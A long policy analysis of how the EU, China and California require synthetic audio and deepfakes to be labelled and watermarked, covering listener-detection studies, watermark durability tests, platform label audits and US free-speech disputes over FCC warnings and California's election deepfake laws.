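The law firm DLA Piper expects marks to disappear as a file moves between companies. Its *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) describes three competent suppliers who each assume another is handling the duty, and advises buyers of AI tools to require in their contracts that marks be preserved. Sinclair's stations had a similar problem with sponsored cancer stories, when one failure to pass on information left many stations without a sponsorship announcement.

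### What the listener hears

A deployer cannot rely on the provider's marks to inform the audience, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without special software. For a video or image, the code calls for an icon with the letters "AI". If the audience can only listen, the deployer must put a short spoken disclaimer in plain language at the start of the deepfake.

When the audio is long or live, the deployer must "where appropriate" add reminders at regular intervals, and at least after interruptions such as advertisements. If the listener has a screen, such as a phone or car display, the deployer must also show a visual label.

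The drafts were more specific. According to *What the EU's New AI Code of Practice Means for Labeling Deepfakes* (Garina, 2026), the first draft, from December 2025, already called for repeated disclaimers in longer recordings. Under the second draft, which the European Commission (2026) published in March, a recording shorter than 30 seconds, such as an advertisement, needed one disclaimer at the start. Longer recordings needed disclaimers at the start, at suitable points in the middle and at the end. The draft listed AI-generated phone calls, podcasts and radio broadcasts among the examples.

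The final code has no 30-second threshold and no compulsory disclaimer at the end. Under the March draft, a 40-second advertisement would have needed at least three disclaimers, which could have taken up a quarter of it. Under the final code it will probably need one. The drawback is that deployers have to decide for themselves when a recording is long enough to need reminders and how often to repeat them. Neither version gives an interval in minutes, whereas the FCC's 1992 example for fiction was every fifteen minutes.

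The Commission's guidelines are firmer. According to the law firm Reed Smith, they say a single disclosure at the start is not enough if the deployer can reasonably foresee that people will miss the beginning. The Federal Radio Commission used the same argument in 1928 to require an announcement before every record. Radio stations always have listeners who tune in late, so a synthetic host on a daily show would need repeated notices. Australia's rule would let the station put one notice on its website instead.

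The spoken disclaimer may be in the language of the recording or in English. Allowing English is convenient for companies that publish across Europe, but a Hungarian listener who speaks no English could hear a fake speech in Hungarian and not understand the disclaimer.

Deployers may use a short sound instead of words, as long as they teach the public what it means. The Commission plans to develop a common sound for the whole EU, which would take less time than a sentence and work in any language. Emergency alert tones in the US also work as a recognizable signal, and the FCC can fine a station for playing them without an emergency. Unless lawmakers protect the AI sound in the same way, someone could add it to a genuine recording of a politician to make people think the recording was fake.

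### Drama and satire

If a deepfake forms part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" work, Article 50 still requires the deployer to disclose it, but in a way that does not spoil the work. For creative audio, the March draft suggested an audible disclaimer, but allowed a notice beside the recording if the disclaimer would affect people's enjoyment of the work. The final code's examples include a note beside the recording in an app, a line in the credits and a notice on the packaging. People must have the information by the time they first encounter the deepfake.

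A podcast listener may see a note in an app, but someone listening to a kitchen radio will not, so a spoken introduction is still the obvious way to tell them the audio is synthetic.

The word "evidently" limits the exception. A new production of *The War of the Worlds* might use a clone of a well-known newsreader's voice to report the Martian landing. Listeners who heard the introduction would know it was a play, but the fiction might not be evident to someone who tuned in twenty minutes later. The more realistic the production, the weaker its claim to lenient treatment, and without that treatment the ordinary rules on reminders apply.

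A listener who tunes in late would also learn less from the label than from a disclaimer under the FCC's hoax rule, because the label discloses only that the voice is artificial, not that the story is fiction. The code's drafters accept this, stating that the label informs people about the content's origin, not its trustworthiness.

### Hosts and the largest platforms

A service that only hosts or distributes other people's recordings is not a deployer, because it did not use AI to make them. According to Reed Smith, the guidelines apply this to online platforms and to broadcasters that only distribute content.

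Article 50 differs clearly from broadcast law in whom it holds responsible. An American licensee is responsible for every programme it airs, and Ofcom held the BBC responsible for a fact that an independent producer had withheld from it. A station that only transmitted a bought-in documentary containing an undisclosed voice clone would not breach Article 50. The duty to disclose the clone would fall on the producer, though the station would still have to obey its own country's broadcasting rules.

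Garina's claim that the platform is responsible when a private person posts a deepfake is only partly true. The platform's duties come from a different law, the Digital Services Act, whose labelling duty applies only to the largest services.

Article 35 of that Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to take reasonable measures against serious risks that their services create, such as harm to elections or public security. One of the measures it lists is to mark deepfakes, including audio, prominently and give users an easy way to flag them. A platform can argue that other measures work better, so the article does not require it to label every deepfake. The article covers platforms that carry the recording publicly, but would generally not reach the private chat group where most people hear the mayor's order.

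A label does not make an illegal recording legal. Garina gives the example of sexual deepfakes of women and teenagers that people made with the chatbot Grok, which French authorities began to investigate in early 2026. Platforms have to remove such material even if it is labelled as AI-made. The fake evacuation order could also be illegal despite a label if national law makes raising a false alarm a crime.

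### Fines and signatories

A company that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to DLA Piper. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The FCC can usually fine a station no more than $62,829 for each violation or each day it continues. Regulators can take a smaller company's size into account.

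National authorities do most of the enforcement. The AI Office, part of the Commission, handles systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. A voice tool that runs on another company's model would normally fall to a national authority. Regulators in 27 countries could therefore disagree about what counts as a deepfake, and the guidelines are meant to prevent this.

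The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories to the code by the end of July. Its updated list has 95 for the provider section and 192 for the deployer section, with some organisations in both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed as providers, as did Resemble.ai, which makes voice-cloning software. ElevenLabs, whose software produced both the fake Biden message and Thy, does not seem to be on the list, though it still has to comply with Article 50. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists ElevenLabs among the companies Google works with on transparency tools, including Google's SynthID watermark.

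The deployers include an airline, a jeweller, a central bank and several news websites. None of Europe's large public broadcasters seems to have signed.

When it signed, Meta warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to the trade news site PPC Land. Meta has an interest in fewer rules, but American radio supports its point, since listeners probably learned little from hearing "This is a phonograph record" before every song. Article 50 reduces this risk by requiring labels only on deepfakes and some text. However, the Commission reads "existing" persons broadly, so many ordinary synthetic voices still need labels.

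### China: the platform has to check

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before Article 50. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued them together with a compulsory technical standard.

Like the EU, China requires both a label that people can perceive and a mark in the file's metadata. It encourages watermarks but does not require them. For audio, the label can be a spoken notice or a rhythmic sound at the start, the end or a suitable point in the middle. The standard sets the rhythm as short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". The EU is still planning a common sound of this kind.

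The AI service is mainly responsible for labelling, so a recording usually has a label before the user receives it. A user can ask for a copy without the audible label. The service may provide one if its terms make the user responsible for labelling, but it must then keep a record of the user for at least six months.

China's measures require anyone who publishes synthetic content online to declare it, including private individuals, whom the EU exempts. They also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide labels. The stranger who cut the label off the mayor's recording could therefore have broken this rule, if the purpose was to deceive.

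Platforms have to look for evidence themselves, and the notice they add depends on what they find:

| What the platform finds | What it tells users |
|---|---|
| The metadata identifies the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects a label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

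Labelling audio as "suspected" synthetic covers uploaders who say nothing, which a question on an upload form cannot do. But a platform's software could mistake a genuine recording for a fake and cast doubt on something a politician really said. Chinese platforms must also verify users' identities, which makes it easier to find someone who lied. If a democracy copied the labelling rules without the identity checks, the rules would be less effective, but adding the checks would expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

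The measures set no fines of their own and leave penalties to other laws.

### California: the user may choose

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. An October 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed it to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. The Act is separate from the state's laws on election deepfakes, which regulate the content of political messages.

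The Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden mark with the company's name, the system and the time in the images, video and audio their systems create. They must also provide a free detector. The Act does not cover text.

Companies must also offer users a visible or audible label, but the user decides whether to include it. This is the main difference from the EU, where a professional user has to disclose a deepfake. In California, an advertising agency could decline the label on a cloned voice without breaking this Act.

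The Act also requires a company that licenses its system to others to bind them by contract to keep the marking function. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled the function, it must withdraw the licence within 96 hours. The state's attorney general, or a city or county lawyer, can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

From 1 January 2027, AB 853 requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to check whether a file has provenance data that follows a recognised standard, and to let users see what the data shows about AI or the device that recorded the file. Where technically feasible, platforms must not knowingly remove this data. Unlike Chinese platforms, they do not have to look for other traces of AI or ask the uploader whether AI was used.

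From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders sold in California must give users the option of marking genuine recordings. A mayor's office could then publish its real announcements with a signed record of when and on what device it made them. If someone faked an announcement with software that adds no mark, a journalist could ask why it lacked the record that the office's other recordings had.

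## Tests of whether labels and marks reach the listener

For the rules in the EU, China and California to work, software must mark a synthetic recording, the mark must last until the recording reaches a platform, the platform must show a label, and the label must change how a listener judges the recording. Researchers have tested each step, but many of the tests on platforms and labels used pictures or text rather than sound.

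### Can listeners hear a clone?

Labels would matter less if people could recognise a voice clone by ear. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested this in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, using 604 online listeners and clones of 220 American speakers. They made the clones with ElevenLabs software, which was also used to generate the fake Biden call.

About half the listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. The researchers had not told this group that some voices were synthetic. When both clips were real recordings of one speaker, the median listener said yes every time. When one clip was a clone, the median listener still said yes 83% of the time. Listeners said yes to two different people with similar voices only 11% of the time, so they were not just agreeing to everything.

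The other 300 listeners knew that some of the voices were AI-generated and judged one clip at a time. They identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% of each expected from guessing. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. The average clip lasted about five seconds and the Biden message about 40, so someone who answered that call had more speech to judge by.

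Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, ran three experiments in October 2024 with 50 British listeners in each. In one, listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of real voices to be human. In another, they judged 70% of clones and 72% of real voices to be human. They judged only about 40% of generic synthetic voices, which imitate nobody in particular, to be human.

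The same experiments suggest that clones can make people doubt genuine speech. Listeners called 81% of the real recordings human when the other voices were generic synthetic ones, but 62% of the same recordings when the other voices were clones. The researchers had removed breaths and other noises from every recording, which may have made the real speakers sound less human.

*VIPBench* (2026) reports that its 1,290 listeners heard a clone as its source speaker in 59% of judgments, a lower figure than Barrington and colleagues report. The *VIPBench* listeners also took two different real speakers for one person 26% of the time, so they seem to have been worse at telling voices apart in general. Inattentive listeners would push both the 59% and the 26% towards 50%, and *VIPBench* excluded nobody, while Barrington and colleagues dropped everyone who failed an attention check. Ten listeners supplied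 30% of the *VIPBench* judgments.

Some smaller studies have found much worse results. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people each heard 16 clips of scam calls and classified 37.5% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Individual scores ranged from 2 to 14, and the sample is too small to support a general figure. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports accuracy between 60% and 80% in a large share of the earlier research it reviews. In one exception, people heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognised it only 37% of the time, so knowing a voice may not protect listeners.

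The evidence on training is mixed. The same review mentions a study in which training sessions helped, but *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in which hearing examples beforehand improved performance only slightly.

The voice clones in the two 2025 studies are at least a year and a half old, and newer ones are probably harder to spot. A regulator that waits for complaints, as Australia's does with synthetic radio hosts, therefore relies on listeners who often can't tell that a voice is synthetic.

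### How long marks last

The European Commission paid for a study of audio marking while experts were drafting its code of practice. In that study, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*, Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026) explain that compressing a file, converting it to another format or adding noise breaks its signed metadata, because the signature covers the exact contents of the original. Even an intact signature shows only who vouched for the file, and the signer may have been wrong, as Lingo was about the caller's number in New Hampshire.

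A watermark is part of the sound, so it can last longer. Serra and colleagues report close to 100% detection of two leading watermarks in clean audio, but they warn that this test is unrealistic because most audio reaches people compressed. They cite a comparison in which common changes to a recording raised the share of wrongly read bits in an older watermark from about 3% to 14%. The share was about 0.5% for a newer watermark, which its developers had trained on such changes.

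*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested seven audio watermark set-ups on 40 speech clips and six pieces of music. The researchers compressed each clip as MP3 and AAC at several quality levels, changed its sampling rate and volume, and added noise. Among the watermarks that kept at least 95% of their bits through ordinary MP3 compression, the open-source AudioSeal offered the best balance of sound quality, durability, speed and cost. In the main test, the researchers lined up each compressed clip with its original before reading the mark, which a journalist who has only the copy cannot do.

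*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) also found that AudioSeal survived MP3 and AAC compression every time. With newer compression software, which uses a neural network to reduce speech to a short code and then generate it again, detection ranged from over 99% to zero, depending on the software and the watermark. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that a watermark's durability depends heavily on which compression software its developers used in training. A watermark that survives compression today may therefore fail when a new kind becomes popular.

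Re-recording is a harder test. Serra and colleagues cite research that found every available audio watermark vulnerable when a recording was played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded with a microphone. People do this innocently, for instance when they film a screen to show a friend. Speed changes, another test in the EU code, still caused difficulty for every method in *NeuMark* (2026).

### Marks that are not there

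A detector can also report a watermark in a recording that has none. It scores each recording and reports a watermark if the score passes a threshold, which developers usually set using clean audio. Processing can raise the scores of unmarked recordings, so a high detection rate may mean only that the detector is flagging nearly everything.

*KeyBound* (2026) shows how much false alarms can inflate a detection rate. After one kind of neural compression, AudioSeal's detector appeared to find 85% of marked recordings, but it also flagged 58% of unmarked ones. When the researchers corrected the threshold to remove the excess false alarms, it found only 9% of the marked recordings. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) reports a similar problem after repeated compression. The table gives AudioSeal's results from all three papers.

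| Treatment of the recordings | Marked recordings detected | Unmarked recordings flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 or AAC compression | 100% | 0% | *Latent Audio Watermarking* |
| Neural compression, three settings | 55% to 91% | 0% | *Latent Audio Watermarking* |
| Neural compression, different software | 85% | 58% | *KeyBound* |
| Repeated neural compression | 82% | 75% | *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* |
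| None (human recordings) | Does not apply | 4.3% | *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* |

The last figure seems to conflict with the result of Kazempourradi and colleagues, whose AudioSeal detector raised no false alarms on unmarked audio. But they had only 46 source clips. If the true rate were 4.3%, a test of that size would still produce no false alarms about one time in eight. They calculate that they would need 3,688 unmarked recordings with no false alarms to show that the rate is below one in a thousand.

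If people uploaded 100,000 genuine recordings to a platform each day, a false-alarm rate of 4.3% would put an AI label on 4,300 of them, and a rate of one in a thousand would mislabel 100. Some of the mislabelled recordings could be real statements by politicians, who could then point to the label and deny having made them.

AudioSeal also carries little information. Its 16 bits allow 65,536 values, enough to show that AI generated a recording but too few to give every recording its own number. When Kazempourradi and colleagues assigned random values to 200 recordings, two recordings received the same value. Naming whoever commissioned a recording, as a sponsorship announcement does, would need a separate database.

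### What platforms do with a mark

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has run two audits of platforms that had promised to label AI content. In the first, it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks in autumn 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled content from its own AI tool but no other AI videos.

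By March 2026 every platform except Instagram had improved. Indicator posted more than 200 new images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

The results depended on the AI tool that made the content as well as the platform. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Meta did not seem to be adding metadata under the main industry standard, C2PA, to images and videos from its meta.ai tool, although it sits on the committee that steers the standard. The device that Indicator used to upload a file also affected the results.

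Both audits tested only pictures and video, so they don't show how often platforms would label a voice recording. Platforms might label audio less often, since a podcast app may have no obvious place for a badge and a car radio has none. The audits took place before the EU and California rules took effect in August 2026, so they measure what companies did voluntarily.

A third test covered the detectors that the new rules require. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies with popular AI generators, including ElevenLabs and the music generator Suno. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one company's detector recognised every image made with that company's own tool. A journalist would therefore struggle to check a suspicious recording even if the company whose tool generated it had added a mark.

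### Asking the uploader

By July 2024, some platforms were labelling AI content automatically and others required users to declare it when they uploaded it, according to Ofcom's discussion paper *Deepfake Defences* (2024).

In March 2024, YouTube began requiring uploaders to disclose realistic synthetic content, including a clone of someone else's voice, but not the use of AI to write a script. Meta began asking users that year to declare realistic-sounding synthetic audio as well as realistic video. TikTok's rule also covered realistic AI-generated sound. In September 2025, Spotify, which receives most of its music through distributors, backed an industry standard that lets artists say whether they used AI for the vocals, the instruments or the production, but it did not require them to say so.

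No public audit seems to have measured how often uploaders answer honestly. An artist with nothing to hide may well tick the box, but Steve Kramer, who organised the fake Biden calls, would have had good reason not to.

### Deezer listens for itself

The music streaming service Deezer uses its own software to detect AI-generated music instead of relying on marks or declarations. It labels the tracks it finds and keeps them out of its recommendations. In October 2026 Deezer reported, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. They accounted for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025 up to 85% of the streams of such tracks were fraudulent, so Deezer has a financial reason to detect these tracks.

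Serra and colleagues explain how software can detect generated music even if nobody marked the file. Many music generators first produce a compressed representation of a song, which a component called a decoder then turns into sound. The decoder leaves faint traces, such as regular peaks at certain frequencies, that differ from one system to another, and software can learn to recognise them.

Serra and colleagues say that detectors perform poorly on audio from generators they weren't trained on, and that people can alter recordings to mislead them. A carelessly trained detector may also learn to recognise a musical genre or a poor recording instead of AI. Deezer's experience shows that a platform can screen music on a large scale, but it is weaker evidence for speech, because a short voice clone on a noisy phone recording gives a detector less to analyse than a complete song.

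### What a label does to belief

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI label made readers think news-like text about policy was less accurate and reduced their interest in the policy it described. The label had no significant effect on their support for the policy or their worry about misinformation online.

The drop in trust has appeared in other settings. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of online book reviews, summarises 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. In another study, 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when the researchers presented the paintings as AI-generated.

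The law firm RPC reports in *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content* that generic AI labels make people less willing to believe and share content even when it is true. A patient who speaks through a voice clone could therefore lose credibility by obeying a labelling rule.

Researchers disagree about when the penalty applies. In the 13 experiments, disclosure reduced trust whether or not participants already suspected AI. But *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study of Airbnb profiles in which an AI label lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI-written profiles. The tasks differed, which may explain the conflict. Social media also mixes human and AI content, so both results would predict a penalty there.

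### The credibility of whatever has no label

Labelling some items can make the others look more trustworthy, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes research in which people found news items without a warning more credible when other items carried one, even after the researchers explained how they chose which items to label.

This could be a serious problem for synthetic audio, since labels on other recordings would make an unmarked clone, produced with software run at home, seem more authentic. But the research concerned warnings that a claim was disputed, not notices that AI produced something. A listener who hears no AI notice might conclude that the speaker is real without concluding that the speaker is right. With a fake order from a mayor, though, believing that the speaker is real would be enough to cause harm.

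According to the same paper, a label's wording, position and appearance all affect what people take it to mean. In the 2025 policy experiment, making the use of AI more prominent reduced the loss of perceived accuracy. This suggests that a fuller explanation may do less harm to honest content than a bare "AI-generated" label, though the evidence is one experiment on text.

None of these experiments tested a spoken disclaimer. A listener who misses a sentence at the start of a broadcast can't go back to it, as a reader can with a label beside an article. The closest evidence may still be the 1938 survey about *The War of the Worlds*, in which people who tuned in late were far more likely to take the play for news.

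### Ofcom's assessment

In July 2025 Ofcom published a discussion paper on four ways to tell people where content came from: watermarks, provenance metadata, AI labels and context annotations. Wiggin's *Deepfakes*, a law firm's summary, describes context annotations as notes from a platform's users or from trusted organisations. They can use these notes to point out that a recording is false or misleading, which an AI label does not show. But somebody has to investigate before writing a note, and many people may have heard the recording by then.

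Ofcom's *How can tech firms help users spot deepfakes?* (2025) draws on earlier research, expert interviews, a survey and interviews with platform users, and Ofcom's own tests of openly available watermarking tools. Ofcom reports that 85% of adults supported AI labels on online platforms but only 34% had ever seen one. It concluded that the four measures can help people think more critically about content if companies test them properly, but that platforms should not leave users to spot deepfakes on their own.

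Ofcom's tests found that basic edits often removed watermarks. This looks worse than the audio results for MP3 and AAC compression, but the announcement covers watermarks in general, and results can vary widely between tools and edits. Ofcom warned against sweeping claims because the technology changes so quickly.

Ofcom also said that labels should explain how AI was used, since much content mixes real and synthetic material. If a mayor's genuine speech contained one cloned sentence, a label saying only "contains AI" would leave listeners to guess which sentence to distrust.

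Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025) recommends combining these four measures with detection software and ways for users to report deepfakes. It says that services under Britain's Online Safety Act do not have to adopt any of the four, though Ofcom will use the findings when it supervises those services.

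## Free-speech limits: the 2026 warnings to stations and California's deepfake laws

A requirement to label or watermark audio has to be lawful as well as effective. In the United States, the First Amendment limits both what a government may forbid people to say and what it may make them say, and it protects radio stations less than websites. These limits matter in two recent disputes, one that began when the FCC's chairman warned broadcasters about hoaxes and fake polls, and another that began when California passed two laws on election deepfakes.

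### Why a station has less protection

The leading case is *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). In late 1964, a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, aired a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused his request for free time to reply. The FCC sided with Cook under its fairness doctrine, which made stations cover public controversies and give time to opposing views. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC without dissent. It reasoned that because frequencies were scarce, nobody had a constitutional right to a licence, and the government could make a licensee share its channel.

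The Court has not extended this argument to newspapers or the internet. In 1974 it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates space in newspapers to answer criticism, and in 1997 it refused to treat the internet as scarce. A law that restricts political speech online because of its content must normally pass strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. For broadcasters, the Court in 1984 required only a substantial interest and a narrowly drawn rule, but the law in that case, which banned editorials on public stations, still failed the test.

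*Red Lion* gave the FCC little power over falsehood. The station had to air a reply but not withdraw the attack, and the FCC did not have to decide whether the preacher had told the truth. The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987 after concluding that scarcity no longer justified it, and Justice Clarence Thomas questioned *Red Lion* in 2009. But the FCC still relies on scarcity. Its May 2026 public notice also cites Congress's decision that broadcasters hold their licences in trust for the public, according to *FCC Puts Broadcasters on Notice of Public Interest Expectations*.

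### Proving news distortion

The FCC's main tool against false news is its policy on news distortion, which dates from 1969. In November 2026 a group of scholars and civil-liberties organisations summarised it in a letter to the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, which a technology policy group published as TechFreedom's *“Fake Polls,” News Distortion, Broadcast Hoaxes and the First Amendment* (2026). A station breaches the policy only if:

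- it distorted the news deliberately, since a mistake or a difference of opinion is not enough;
- evidence from outside the broadcast shows this;
- the evidence implicates the licensee's owners, top managers or news managers, and not just a reporter;
- the distortion concerned a significant event and was more than an incidental detail.

Because the FCC requires outside evidence, it cannot judge the news just by watching it. A viewer's recording and claim that a report was slanted are not enough, though a memo from the news director or proof of a bribe might be. In the 1969 case over the CBS documentary *Hunger in America*, critics said that a dying baby CBS had presented as a victim of hunger had been born prematurely. The FCC took no action against the network and wrote that it was not the national arbiter of the truth. In 1985 a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's refusal to act on a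 doctor's complaint about a *60 Minutes* report on insurance fraud.

The policy is broader than the 1992 hoax rule because it covers any significant event and does not require harm. But it is also narrower, since a presenter's private prank would not implicate the managers. Like the FCC's other policies, it cannot lead to a fine.

A station that knowingly aired a voice clone would probably leave better evidence than one that slanted an interview. If a news director ordered a clone of the mayor and broadcast it as a genuine interview, investigators could look for the script, the invoice and the account history at the voice company. A newsroom fooled by an outsider would not have breached the policy.

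### From "hoaxes and news distortions" to fake polls

On 14 March 2026 President Trump complained that *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* had run misleading headlines about an Iranian strike on American refuelling planes in Saudi Arabia. Neither newspaper needs a licence. Less than three hours later, Carr posted that broadcasters were "running hoaxes and news distortions" and would lose their licences if they did not change course before renewal. The next day Trump threatened unnamed media outlets with treason charges over false information.

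On 28 April the FCC ordered ABC to apply for renewal of its broadcast licences years before the applications were due. The scholars present this as Carr acting on the March threat. The timing suggests that motive but doesn't establish it. The FCC's rules let it require an early application if it considers one essential to a hearing or investigation, which is a much lower standard than proving distortion.

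ABC filed for its eight stations on 28 May and attached an objection calling the order an "effort to suppress free speech under the guise of bureaucratic process". The same day, the FCC issued a public notice reminding all broadcasters of their public interest obligations and listing early renewal among the steps it may take against a station that has failed to meet them.

ABC also sued the FCC in federal court in Washington. In September Mark Fowler, the FCC's chairman under President Reagan, filed a brief supporting ABC. He wrote that the agency had never "acted so corruptly and unlawfully" against broadcasters' free-speech rights.

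The dispute then moved to elections. In late August Trump reported the NBC presenter Kristen Welker to the FCC for saying that his endorsements in the primaries had produced "mixed results". According to the scholars, at least two candidates for Congress and three for governor whom he had endorsed had lost. Carr said Trump was "over the target". *Carr Warns Broadcasters about Airing Fake Polls* (Hearn, 2026) reports that, in a Fox News interview, Carr expressed concern that fake polls could suppress turnout and said the FCC might issue guidance.

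The warning came on 21 October, after news that the firm Wedgewood Polls had fabricated polls in races across the country, according to *FCC head Brendan Carr targets broadcasters for airing false polls* (Rowe, 2026). Carr told stations not to engage in news distortion or broadcast hoaxes "by airing Polls that would violate their regulatory obligations". Talkers noted that Carr gave no examples. Anna Gomez, the only Democratic commissioner, replied that neither rule applies to a station that reports polling data in good faith.

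### Would a fake poll break the rules?

The hoax rule covers broadcasts about crimes or catastrophes, so it does not cover a poll. Even if inventing a poll could be fraud, the rule concerns what the broadcast is about, not how somebody produced it. The rule also requires knowledge, and the scholars say there is no evidence that any broadcaster's managers knew about Wedgewood. The harm Carr described, to "voter turnout and enthusiasm", does not count under the rule either.

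The news distortion policy fits better, but only if a news director knew that Wedgewood had invented its figures and aired them as genuine. An internal email showing that knowledge would be the kind of outside evidence the FCC needs. After 21 October, a station would also have found it harder to claim ignorance about the firm's polls. Nobody seems to have accused a station of knowingly airing invented figures, and Welker's remark about endorsements falls far short of that.

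Carr's stated reason was that fake polls interfere with the electoral process. The scholars answer that the Supreme Court has read "process" narrowly, to mean things such as campaign-free zones around polling places and rules about who may appear on the ballot. In their view, a government may stop people from lying to voters about how to vote, but has much less power to restrict claims about who is winning.

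Carr's warnings may affect stations even if the FCC never brings a case. Gomez said in July that station groups across the country had asked her office which topics were now too risky to cover. A station cannot easily challenge a social media post in court as it could a fine. This is a drawback of the licensing system, because a regulator that decides whether a company keeps its channel can pressure programmes that break no rule.

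### What California asked of speakers

On 17 September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on election deepfakes. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) banned people from knowingly distributing advertisements or other election messages that contained "materially deceptive content" in the 120 days before an election. Such content was digitally created or altered sound or pictures that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. The ban covered fakes that portrayed candidates saying things they never said, if these were likely to harm the candidates' reputation or chances. It also covered fakes about election officials or voting equipment that were likely to undermine confidence in a result.

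The distributor had to know that the content was false or recklessly disregard the truth. Candidates, election officials and anyone who saw or heard the fake could sue.

The law made exceptions for satire and for candidates who made deepfakes of themselves, but only if the recordings were labelled. A satirical recording had to carry the sentence "This audio has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody." A clear voice had to read it at the start and the end, and at least every two minutes in recordings longer than two minutes. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis shows that an earlier state law used the same two-minute interval.

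A ten-minute comedy podcast would therefore have needed at least six announcements, while the FCC's 1992 example for fiction would have needed two. In a 30-second radio spoof, the two compulsory sentences could have taken up a quarter of the time. By requiring the label to be in the language of the recording, the law did solve a problem that the EU code leaves open.

Broadcasters got easier terms. A station could air a paid deepfake if it had told the buyer about the restrictions and labels, or if federal law barred it from altering a candidate's advertisement. It could also play a fake in a news report if it made clear that the recording was not genuine.

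### What California asked of platforms

The companion law, AB 2655, applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. X Corp., which wants to end the law's requirements, describes them in its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026). A platform had to give Californians a way to report deceptive election content and had to answer each report within 36 hours. If the content met the law's definition, the platform had 72 hours to remove it or, depending on the date and type of content, to label it. It also had to find and remove copies of anything it had taken down.

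Candidates and officials who disagreed with a platform's decision could ask a court to order removal. Nobody could sue under the law over a wrongful removal, so the safest course for a platform was to take down anything doubtful. X also points to the scale of the task, with about 170 billion posts a year and at least 866 people who would count as candidates in the 2026 elections. A state legislative committee had warned that platforms would need to know who was a candidate, when the election was and whether the candidate had really said the words.

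### A parody of Kamala Harris

The test case concerned a mock campaign advertisement that Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", published in July 2024. In it, an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled it as parody. Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal", according to Spoto (2025), in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. Kohls's lawyers sued minutes after Newsom signed the laws, as they recount in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee filed their own suits.

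Judge John Mendez of the federal court in Sacramento ruled against both laws in August 2025, on different grounds.

### Section 230 and the platforms

A judge struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 says that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of what somebody else supplies, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. The judge reasoned that deciding whether to take down a post is what publishers do, so a law that penalises a platform for leaving one up treats the platform as a publisher. He thought a compulsory label was similar to editing, because it changes how the post appears. He also struck down the duty to provide a reporting system, because it existed to serve the removal and labelling duties.

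California replied that the law did not treat platforms as publishers, because it left them no editorial choice. X answered that Section 230 forbids taking away that choice, and that platforms would still have to judge which videos were deceptive and which were satire. At a hearing, the state's lawyers could not say whether the Harris video counted as deceptive, which supports X's second point.

Section 230 generally shields online hosts from liability under state law for their users' recordings, even after someone reports them. Broadcasters have far less protection for what others air on their stations. WHBI's owner, for example, lost its licence renewal in the 1970s partly because it did not know what its time brokers were airing.

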